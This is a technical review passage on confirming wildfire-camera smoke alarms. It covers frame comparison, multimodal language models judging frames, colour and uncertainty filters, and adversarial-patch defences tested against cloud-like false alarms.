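The system in *veriFIRE* first aligns the earlier frame with the current one, because the aircraft has moved between them. Its developers trained the second network on artificial examples, in which a simulator adds the signal of a fire to the current frame and leaves the earlier one unchanged, so the network learns to detect what is new. In infrared, a fire's heat usually distinguishes it from cloud, but a smoke detector trained this way could raise a false alarm over any cloud that had drifted into view since the earlier frame.

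Simply subtracting one frame from the other doesn't work. With equal time gaps, the simple comparison program in *AI4Fire* flagged 56 percent of the smoky frames and 49 percent of the clear ones. It flagged 43 and 36 percent with a 10-minute gap, and 75 and 61 percent with a 30-minute gap. The program also counted changes in the light and the clouds, which increased with the gap.

### A language model as judge

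A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, could compare frames more intelligently. *AI4Fire* tested six of these models. In its main experiment, each model judged 112 smoky frames and 84 clear ones, first by themselves and then each with an earlier smoke-free frame from the same camera.

| Model | Smoke found, one frame | Smoke found, with earlier frame | False alarms, one frame | False alarms, with earlier frame |
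|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.4% | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 64.3% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | 73.2% | 0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.3% | 74.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 54.5% | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 55.4% | 2.4% | 6.0% |

Every model found more smoke with the earlier frame. Their combined false alarms also rose, from 5 to 14 out of 504 judgments. The unequal time gaps in this experiment may have helped them, but they also found more smoke in the repeat with matched gaps, and the gain was about the same for gaps of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Of ten other models tested with the original gaps, nine found more smoke with the earlier frame, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite found less, falling from 32 to 22 percent.

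These results suggest that an earlier frame makes models more likely to report smoke, whereas a second check must be good at rejecting false alarms. The models reliably reject clear frames, but the researchers did not test them on a detector's false alarms, so the share of those they would let through (g in the formula) is unknown.

It is easier to estimate how much smoke the system would miss. Even with the earlier frame, the models missed between 26 and 45 percent of the smoky frames. If the best model could veto any alarm from a detector that missed only 1 percent, the system would miss roughly 27 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because a plume that a detector has already found tends to be easier to see.

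Many of those misses would only delay the alarm, because the model can check the next frame too. When GPT-6 Astra was also given the earlier frame, it found smoke in 57 percent of frames taken five minutes after the plume became visible. Each of the 28 sequences had four smoky frames taken over 40 minutes, and the model found smoke in at least one of the four in 26 sequences. An operator could therefore let the model lower an alarm's priority instead of deleting it, and run it again on a new frame a minute later.

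SmokeBench, the earlier test by Qi and colleagues, gives stronger reason for caution about small areas of smoke. It also reports results for four open models on 1,000 smoke-free images.

| Model | Smoke found, smallest fifth | Smoke found, all sizes | False alarms on smoke-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.8% | 38.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 4.1% | 24.4% | 1.7% |
| InternVL3 14B | 9.0% | 35.9% | 1.5% |
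| Idefics2 8B | 48.2% | 59.2% | 50.2% |

The first three rarely raise false alarms, mostly because they rarely report smoke at all. If used to check alarms, they would reject at least nine in ten of the smallest plumes. Idefics2 performed close to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro found much more smoke, but Qi and colleagues give no false alarm rates for them, so we can't tell how well they would check alarms. All these models are older than most of those in *AI4Fire*.

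General-purpose models are also poor at locating smoke. When Qi and colleagues asked them to draw boxes around it, the four models in the table had an average IoU of almost zero, compared with 0.77 for a specialised YOLOv8n detector. It is sensible to use the detector to find the region and the language model to judge a crop of it. Qi and colleagues came close to testing this when they cut each image into 12 tiles and asked about each tile separately. The tiles Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose had an average overlap of 0.46 with the correct ones. When the same model was given the whole image and asked which cells of a 25-cell grid contained smoke, the overlap was zero. The comparison is rough because the grids differ, but it favours showing the model a crop.

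Cropping may also help by preserving detail. In a small trial for *AI4Fire*, widening the images from 1,024 to 1,568 pixels raised the share of smoke frames detected from 53.5 to 62.8 percent, a gain of four frames out of 43. A crop at full resolution keeps still more detail. The judge should probably see the whole frame too, because a wisp of smoke is harder to interpret without its surroundings.

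### Rescoring by uncertainty, colour and texture

Some checks re-examine the same picture and adjust the score of each box. They can help only if the picture contains useful information that the detector did not use.

A developer can use uncertainty to check an alarm by training several copies of a detector and lowering the score of any box on which they disagree. One simple version multiplies the score s by 1 − u, where u is an estimate of uncertainty between 0 and 1. This works if clouds make the model uncertain, but they made the satellite classifier that Chodavarapu tested more confident. Given its average uncertainty for each kind of picture, a score of 0.80 would fall to 0.74 on a clean picture but only to 0.77 on a slightly cloudy one. That classifier differs from a camera-based detector in many ways, but the result is a good reason to measure u on known false alarms before relying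 on it. Copies trained on the same data may also agree on the same wrong answer.

Colour filters have given discouraging results on still pictures. Dumitru and Spînu ran their confidence, size and colour filters, without any confirmation over time, on the 4,306 test pictures of D-Fire. False alarms fell from 19.4 to 8.9 percent, but the share of pictures with fire or smoke that the system detected fell from 89.7 to 53.6 percent. The filters let through 46 percent of the false alarms and 60 percent of the correct ones. Discarding alarms at random would have let through about the same share of each, so the filters were only slightly better than chance.

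The colour filter alone accounted for 54 percent of the correct detections that the system rejected. This is roughly what the scattering model predicts, since grey smoke and grey cloud can have identical colours. Dumitru and Spînu reply that they designed the filters for video and that still pictures make them look too strict. They have a point, because a plume that fails the filters in one video frame may pass a moment later, though a camera that takes one frame a minute gives the plume far fewer chances to pass.

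The size filter is a poor fit for wildfire cameras too, because it rejects any box that covers less than 0.3 percent of the frame. In a frame of 3,072 by 2,048 pixels, that threshold is equivalent to a square about 137 pixels on each side, which is larger than any smoke box in the two smallest of SmokeBench's five size groups.

A texture check might look for the streaks and curls inside a plume. None of these studies tested one separately on clouds. The check would have the best chance of working on a full-resolution crop, because shrinking the frame removes the fine detail it needs.

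### Weather data, satellites, a second camera and people

Information from outside the camera is more likely to be independent of the detector's mistakes. However, these checks are supported mostly by plausible arguments, and hardly anyone has measured their effect on false alarms.

Weather data can show that fog is likely, but not whether a particular wisp is fog. Based on the earlier weather table, ignoring all alarms in fog and low cloud would remove 70 percent of the false alarms but leave the cameras useless a tenth of the time. Requiring an extra confirming frame in fog uses the same information less drastically.

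Satellites provide smoke maps and heat readings for checking an alarm. The smoke maps can confuse smoke with cloud, just as the camera can. *Harnessing Self-Supervised Deep Learning and Geostationary Remote Sensing* reports many cases in which operational satellite products labelled a thick smoke plume as cloud and gave no readings of the pollutants in it. Heat readings can help distinguish the two because a cloud doesn't produce the heat of a fire. But a young fire may be too small for the satellite to register, and cloud can hide it.

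A heat reading should therefore be used to confirm an alarm, but the lack of one should never be used to dismiss it. Suppose a satellite registers heat at 20 percent of real young fires and at 0.1 percent of false alarms (invented figures). In the two-stage example at the start of this section, with 570 true and 4,824 false alarm frames a day, 11 percent of the alarms were true. A heat reading at the same place raises the chance that an alarm is true to 96 percent, while the lack of one lowers it only to 9 percent.

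A second camera with a different view can rule out dirt on the lens, glare and faults in a single picture. Bearings from the two cameras also locate the object, which shows whether it is touching the ground or well above it, but not what it is made of. A cloud resting on a ridge appears there in both views, and two copies of the same detector may well misclassify it as smoke both times.

In practice, camera networks rely on human review to check alarms. Measuring how much review contributed in the trial of Pano AI's cameras would require a count of the alerts that staff rejected. Wang and colleagues note that even people struggle to recognise smoke in single FIgLib frames, and Dewangan and colleagues report that SmokeyNet "rivals human performance" on the collection. A reviewer should therefore get a short sequence, with an earlier clear frame beside it.

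Review time also limits how many alarms can be checked. At ten seconds per frame, 4,824 false alarm frames take 13 hours a day to review, and the 29,000 frames from the example with correlated errors take 81 hours. Grouping alarms into episodes reduces both figures, especially in fog.

### Which clouds each check would stop

The table gives the expected result for three kinds of cloud. These results are inferred from how each check works, because no published experiment has compared all the checks.

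| Check | Cloud pasted into one frame | Real drifting cloud | Persistent fog bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place in several frames | Stops it | Stops small, fast clouds | Lets it through |
| Growth from a fixed origin | Stops it | Usually stops it | Uncertain, especially while the fog is forming |
| Earlier clear frame | Lets it through | Usually lets it through | Stops it only if the fog was already there |
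| Uncertainty or colour | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Second camera | Stops it | Lets it through if both models mistake it for smoke | Lets it through if both models mistake it for smoke |
| Person with a sequence of frames | Stops it | Usually stops it | Often stops it |

Earlier and later frames work well together because an operator can use them to rule out both what was already there and what soon leaves. A fog bank that has just formed on a ridge passes both checks, as does a new plume, so an operator most needs a person or an independent measurement to tell these two apart.

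The first column can also mislead testers. A cloud pasted into a single frame disappears in the next one, so almost any confirmation rule will reject it and the system will look far better than it is. To test a system that uses sequences, the tester should paste the cloud into every frame. In one version, the cloud should drift a realistic distance between frames, about 60 pixels in the example above. In another, it should stay on the ridge and slowly thicken. The control should be a cut-out of real smoke that grows from a fixed point.

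## Defences built for adversarial patches

An attacker who can paste a cloud into every frame can get past a check against later frames, so an operator who fears tampering may want software that looks for the tampering itself. Researchers have built many such defences. Sharma and colleagues distinguish patch detection, which finds whether and where a picture contains a patch, from patch defence, which stops the patch from changing the answer. Both assume that somebody has added something to the picture. If a smoke detector mistakes a real cloud for smoke, the error comes from the model and there is no patch to find.

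Almost nobody has measured whether these defences detect cloud-like patches or how often they flag real clouds, though an operator would want to know both. Most published tests use patches that hide people or vehicles, causing misses rather than false alarms. Only one experiment described below involves cloud, and it spreads the cloud over whole satellite images.

### Looking for unusual texture

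Many tuned patches look like colourful static, so some defences search for regions with too much fine detail. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) finds the regions where brightness changes most sharply from pixel to pixel and smooths them before the model sees the picture. Jedi looks for high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. For a small window of the picture, entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

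where p_k is the share of pixels with grey level k. If the pixels of a patch spread evenly over 128 grey levels, the entropy is 7 bits. Say that foliage spreads over 64 levels and a soft cloud over eight, which gives 6 and 3 bits (the numbers of levels are invented). A threshold of 6.5 bits catches the patch and ignores the cloud. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the cloud would flag the whole forest.

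In this example the method would also leave a real cloud untouched, so it would not reduce ordinary false alarms. A cut-out with a hard edge might still trigger LGS because brightness jumps at the border, but careful blending removes that jump. There seems to be no published test of LGS or Jedi on real or pasted clouds.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on 94 types of patch. They found that an attacker can get past LGS fairly easily by tuning the patch to be smooth as well as effective. Jedi held up better, because lowering a patch's entropy also made the patch less effective. The tuned fog described earlier was smooth and still changed labels, but it covered the whole picture, so it is weak evidence about what a small, smooth patch could do.

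### Training a model to find patches

A developer can also train a detector on pictures with patches pasted in, so that it draws boxes around patches instead of smoke. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten conspicuous patches from earlier research into satellite pictures and trained a detector to find them. The detector scored an F1 of 0.999 on 1,029 test pictures. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed patches and false detections lower it.

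He then made 24 new patches to hide vehicles in drone pictures and trained a second patch detector on ten of them. Its average F1 over all 24 was 0.68, so the patches were still easier to detect than unpatched vehicles, for which the F1 was 0.55. But two black-and-white patches scored only 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suggests that they differed too much from the colour patches used in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names, and four other grey patches that were not used in training scored 0.61 to 0.89.

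Smaller and more translucent patches were harder to find, which suggests that thin haze would also be hard to detect this way. The study did not measure false alarms about vehicles. Van Etten left for future work the question of whether a pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full car park, which is the closest parallel to a cloud reported as smoke.

Later work confirms that these detectors do best on patches like those in their training data. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained a defence called SAC, which marks and removes a patch's pixels. Its F1 score was 0.83 on the kinds of attack it had learned from and 0.04 on others. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained classifiers to separate patched pictures from clean ones. Features from VGG16 worked best on familiar patches, but those from a transformer worked better on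 unfamiliar ones, so a developer who tests only familiar patches may choose the wrong network. Kumar and Agarwal also added grain to the pictures, but no fog or cloud.

Zheng and colleagues ran the most useful test of natural-looking patches. They used three attacks that hide people from detectors. AdvPatch produces noisy patches, while GNAP and DM-NAP use image generators to produce more natural ones. Without a defence, the average precision (AP) for people was 33.9 out of 100 under AdvPatch, 73.5 under GNAP and 71.2 under DM-NAP. The table shows how many points each defence added and how well the region it marked overlapped the patch, measured as intersection over union (IoU) in percent.

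| Defence | AP gain: AdvPatch | AP gain: GNAP | AP gain: DM-NAP | Overlap: AdvPatch | Overlap: GNAP | Overlap: DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Adyolo | 23.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 17.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| NAPGuard | 40.5 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 65.2 | 10.6 | 35.0 |
| PAD | 34.5 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 21.4 | 25.5 | 18.6 |
| DIFFender | 17.7 | −6.0 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 7.7 |
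| NutNet | 38.4 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 13.0 |

The small gains against natural-looking patches exaggerate the problem, because those patches did less damage and left less to repair. The overlap is more informative. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard, which learned from example patches, located the natural-looking ones much less well than the others. PAD, which looks for regions that don't fit the rest of the scene, located both kinds about equally well. DIFFender and NutNet use generative models, which learn what ordinary pictures look like. DIFFender also did about equally well on both kinds, though its overlap was low, while NutNet did better on GNAP and worse on DM-NAP. A natural appearance therefore seems to hinder defences that recognise familiar patches more than those that search for things out of place. A cloud above a ridge is not out of place, however, so PAD's result does not carry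 over to clouds.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports a better result, though the comparison is loose. Its defence combines an analysis of the picture's coarse and fine patterns with adversarial training, and its detector kept an AP of at least 89.6 against several ready-made, natural-looking patches that had not been tuned against the defence. Patches can also avoid notice by being barely visible, and *IAP* (2025) reports that such patches got past six defences, including Jedi, SAC and DIFFender.

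More varied training examples help. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on their own collection, its AP under DM-NAP rose from 71.4 to 85.7. A developer could likewise train a patch detector on pasted clouds, but the detector would have to distinguish them from real ones, and good blending leaves few differences. A detector that misses those differences can catch pasted clouds only by flagging clouds in general, so it would also report attacks when the clouds or fog are real.

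Some defences are also slow. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, so checking all 1.44 million daily frames in the earlier example would require 500 machines running continuously. Checking only the frames that set off an alarm would require about six machines.

### Covering parts of the picture

Masking defences do not need to know what a patch looks like. They cover parts of the picture and check whether the answer changes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the best-known one, PatchCleanser, which uses two rounds of masks. Here is a small version for a smoke classifier, with the picture divided into quarters A to D and any patch small enough to fit inside one quarter:

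1. Cover each quarter in turn and record the four answers. If they agree, give that answer.
2. If they disagree, go back to the mask that produced the minority answer. Leave it in place and cover each of the other quarters as well, one at a time.
3. If the minority answer survives every second mask, give that answer. Otherwise, give the majority answer.

A full system uses many overlapping masks, so at least one covers the patch wherever it is. The table shows what the small version does with four pictures.

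| Picture | A covered | B covered | C covered | D covered | B and another covered | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hillside, tuned patch in B | Smoke | No smoke | Smoke | Smoke | No smoke | No smoke, correct |
| Small real cloud in B, misread as smoke | Smoke | No smoke | Smoke | Smoke | No smoke | No smoke, correct |
| Young plume in B | Smoke | No smoke | Smoke | Smoke | No smoke | No smoke, a miss |
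| Fog across all quarters, misread as smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Not needed | Smoke, a false alarm |

The answers for the first three pictures are the same. Masking removes the false alarm caused by the small cloud, but it also discards the young plume, because one mask covers the only smoke in the picture.

A better rule for combining the answers would not solve this. Suppose a system guarantees that no patch up to a certain size can change its answer from "no smoke" to "smoke" on a particular clear hillside. The patch could be a photograph of a real plume, and the system would still have to answer "no smoke". It would then have to give the same answer to a real plume that looks the same in the same place. A system that guarantees against small false alarms will therefore miss small fires, at least when it sees only one frame.

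This is a serious problem because the patches these defences are built for can be much larger than a young plume. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. For 62.1 percent, it could guarantee the correct answer against any square patch covering 2 percent of the pixels. In a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, such a patch is about 90 pixels wide, while the young plume in the earlier example was 14 pixels wide. Objects in ImageNet pictures tend to be much larger than that plume, so a mask usually leaves enough of them visible.

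The fog in the last row shows the limit of such a guarantee. PatchCleanser guarantees that if the classifier gives the same answer under every pair of masks, no patch of the stated size can change that answer. The proof does not require the answer to be right, so if the classifier misreads a fog bank as smoke under every pair of masks, the guarantee applies to that false alarm too. It covers patches an attacker might add to a picture, not mistakes caused by real clouds already in the scene.

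A system can also issue a warning when the masked answers disagree, instead of correcting the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) evaluates warnings of this general kind, including how often they appear on unaltered ImageNet pictures when the assumed patch is 32 pixels wide. An operator can't use that rate to predict how often a foggy hillside would produce a warning. In the small example, the patch, the cloud and the plume would all produce a warning. It would show that the alarm depends on one small region, but so do alarms for most early fires.

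### Cleaning the picture first

Cleaning methods redraw the picture before it reaches the model. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes VisionGuard, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures back into ordinary ones. VisionGuard adds noise to the picture and then removes it in steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too.

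On a set of aerial pictures, an attack that slightly altered pixels across the whole image reduced a classifier's accuracy from 87.1 percent to zero, and cleaning restored it to 63.0 percent. But cleaning also reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures to 70.9 percent. On these figures, cleaning every picture would raise overall accuracy only if an attacker had altered more than about a fifth of them. A wildfire network that faced few or no attacks would mostly lose accuracy. The test did not include patches, and a generator that has learned from ordinary pictures may well leave a cloud-like patch in place.

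Sun, Fu and colleagues built a cleaner specifically for tuned cloud and presented it at the WACV computer vision conference in 2024, in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*. Salient object detection marks the pixels of the most prominent objects in a picture, such as a ship or an airport. To add cloud, they multiply a clear picture I by an exposure factor E and then blend in a white artificial cloud of opacity M, using the opacity formula given earlier. The attack starts from an ordinary artificial cloud and changes M by up to 0.03 and E by up to 0.06 at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second network penalises results that don't look like ordinary cloud.

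The defence, DefenseNet, is a network that takes in the cloudy picture and tries to return the clear one. It sits in front of the object detector, which stays unchanged. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Tune a cloud against the object detector for ten steps.
2. Make a second copy of the cloudy picture with random changes to the cloud and exposure, so that DefenseNet also learns to handle attacks it hasn't seen.
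3. Clean both copies and adjust DefenseNet to bring the results I′ and I′_g closer to the clear picture and to each other, by reducing |I′ − I| + |I′_g − I| + 0.1 × |I′ − I′_g|.

Sun and colleagues used EORSSD, a public collection of overhead pictures, and made a cloudy copy of it called EORSSDc. The table gives the F-measure of DAFNet, the object detector they attacked. The F-measure measures, from 0 to 1, how well the pixels DAFNet marks match the real objects. The last column is for a version of DefenseNet built on FFA-Net, an existing haze-removal network.

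| Picture | No defence | JPEG compression | DefenseNet | DefenseNet with FFA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.905 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ordinary artificial cloud | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| Tuned cloud | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| Cloud plus one type of tuned noise (VMIFGSM) | 0.133 | 0.271 | 0.327 | 0.534 |

Against the tuned cloud, DefenseNet restored almost all of the performance that DAFNet had under ordinary cloud. It also helped three other object detectors that were not used in its training. U2Net's score, for example, rose from 0.550 to 0.764. The noise attack in the last row was much harder to undo.

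The results on ordinary cloud are less favourable. Sun and colleagues conclude that their defence keeps strong performance on pictures without an attack, but this holds only for the version with FFA-Net, which gained 0.007; the standard version lost 0.051. They give no results for clear pictures after cleaning, so a user can't tell how the defence affects performance on them.

Simple JPEG compression reversed more than half of the damage done by the tuned cloud. This suggests that much of the attack's effect came from fine detail that compression removes, and less from the cloud's visible shape. If so, the experiment tests pixel noise inside a cloud more than it tests misleading cloud shapes.

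The experiment also did not include an attacker who knows about the defence. The paper calls an attack "white-box" if DefenseNet saw that type of attack in training, but in every case the attacker tuned the cloud against DAFNet alone. A proper test would tune the cloud against DefenseNet and DAFNet together, so that it still did harm after cleaning.

A more basic problem for smoke detection is that a cloud remover may also erase a young plume that looks like thin cloud. No published study has tested DefenseNet on smoke. Anyone who tries it should first run smoky frames through it and measure the miss rate for faint plumes.

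### Inserting patches that reveal an attack

Feng and colleagues defend a detector by inserting patches of their own. A "canary" is a small picture, such as a zebra, that they tune so that the detector recognises it in a normal picture but misses it near an adversarial patch. The software works as follows:

1. Run the detector and look for weak boxes, whose scores are too low to count as detections but high enough to suggest a hidden object. If there are none, treat the picture as safe.
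2. Insert a canary at or near each weak box and run the detector again.
3. Report an attack if the detector misses any canary.

A "woodpecker" is a patch tuned to undo the attack. The software reports an attack if adding the woodpecker to the image lets it detect a person it missed the first time.

The canary raised false alarms on 4.9 percent of 6,071 unattacked pictures, the woodpecker on 1.4 percent, and the two together on 5.5 percent. Rates for the comparison methods ranged from 0.4 percent for SAC, which missed most attacks, to 28.2 percent for ObjectSeeker. DetectorGuard, which like ObjectSeeker has mathematical guarantees, had a rate of 15.5 percent. If the 5.5 percent rate held on the network of 1,000 cameras, the canary and woodpecker together would raise about 79,000 false alarms a day.

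Feng and colleagues traced the false alarms to complex backgrounds that hide the canary, and to areas that look slightly like the target, which the woodpecker can push over the threshold. The method misses an attack when the patch is too weak to disturb the canary, or when the object is too badly damaged for the woodpecker to restore. On natural-looking patches, the canary and woodpecker together scored an F1 between 0.86 and 1.00.

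They also tested attackers who knew the defence. With one canary in a fixed position, the attackers got past it in 338 of 488 pictures. When the software chose at random among three canaries and two positions, the attackers never succeeded, even after more than 900 hours of computation. This is good evidence for randomising a defence, though a better attack might still succeed.

The method is poorly suited to a cloud that causes a false alarm, because it looks for objects that a patch has hidden, while the cloud adds a detection. If the cloud produces a box with a score of 0.62 and there are no weak boxes, the software treats the picture as safe without inserting anything. If a real cloud produces only a weak box, a woodpecker tuned for smoke might strengthen it and cause a new false alarm. Both points follow from the design, but no published test has confirmed either.

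### Testing a defence on clouds

A tester can fill this gap with the patches and controls described earlier. The defence should run on frames with pasted clouds, pasted local background, real clouds and real smoke, and the tester should count how often it flags each kind. The results for two defences might look like this:

| Frames (invented figures) | Flagged by defence X | Flagged by defence Y |
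|---|---|---|
| Pasted cloud | 80% | 80% |
| Pasted local background | 78% | 3% |
| Real cloud | 4% | 76% |
| Real smoke | 3% | 70% |

The two defences look equally good when tested only on pasted clouds. Defence X has learned to recognise pasting, so it could help against someone who alters the camera's files, but it would leave nearly all false alarms from real clouds. Defence Y flags anything that looks like a pale veil. An operator who used it to cancel alarms would remove most false alarms from clouds but also lose 70 percent of the real smoke.
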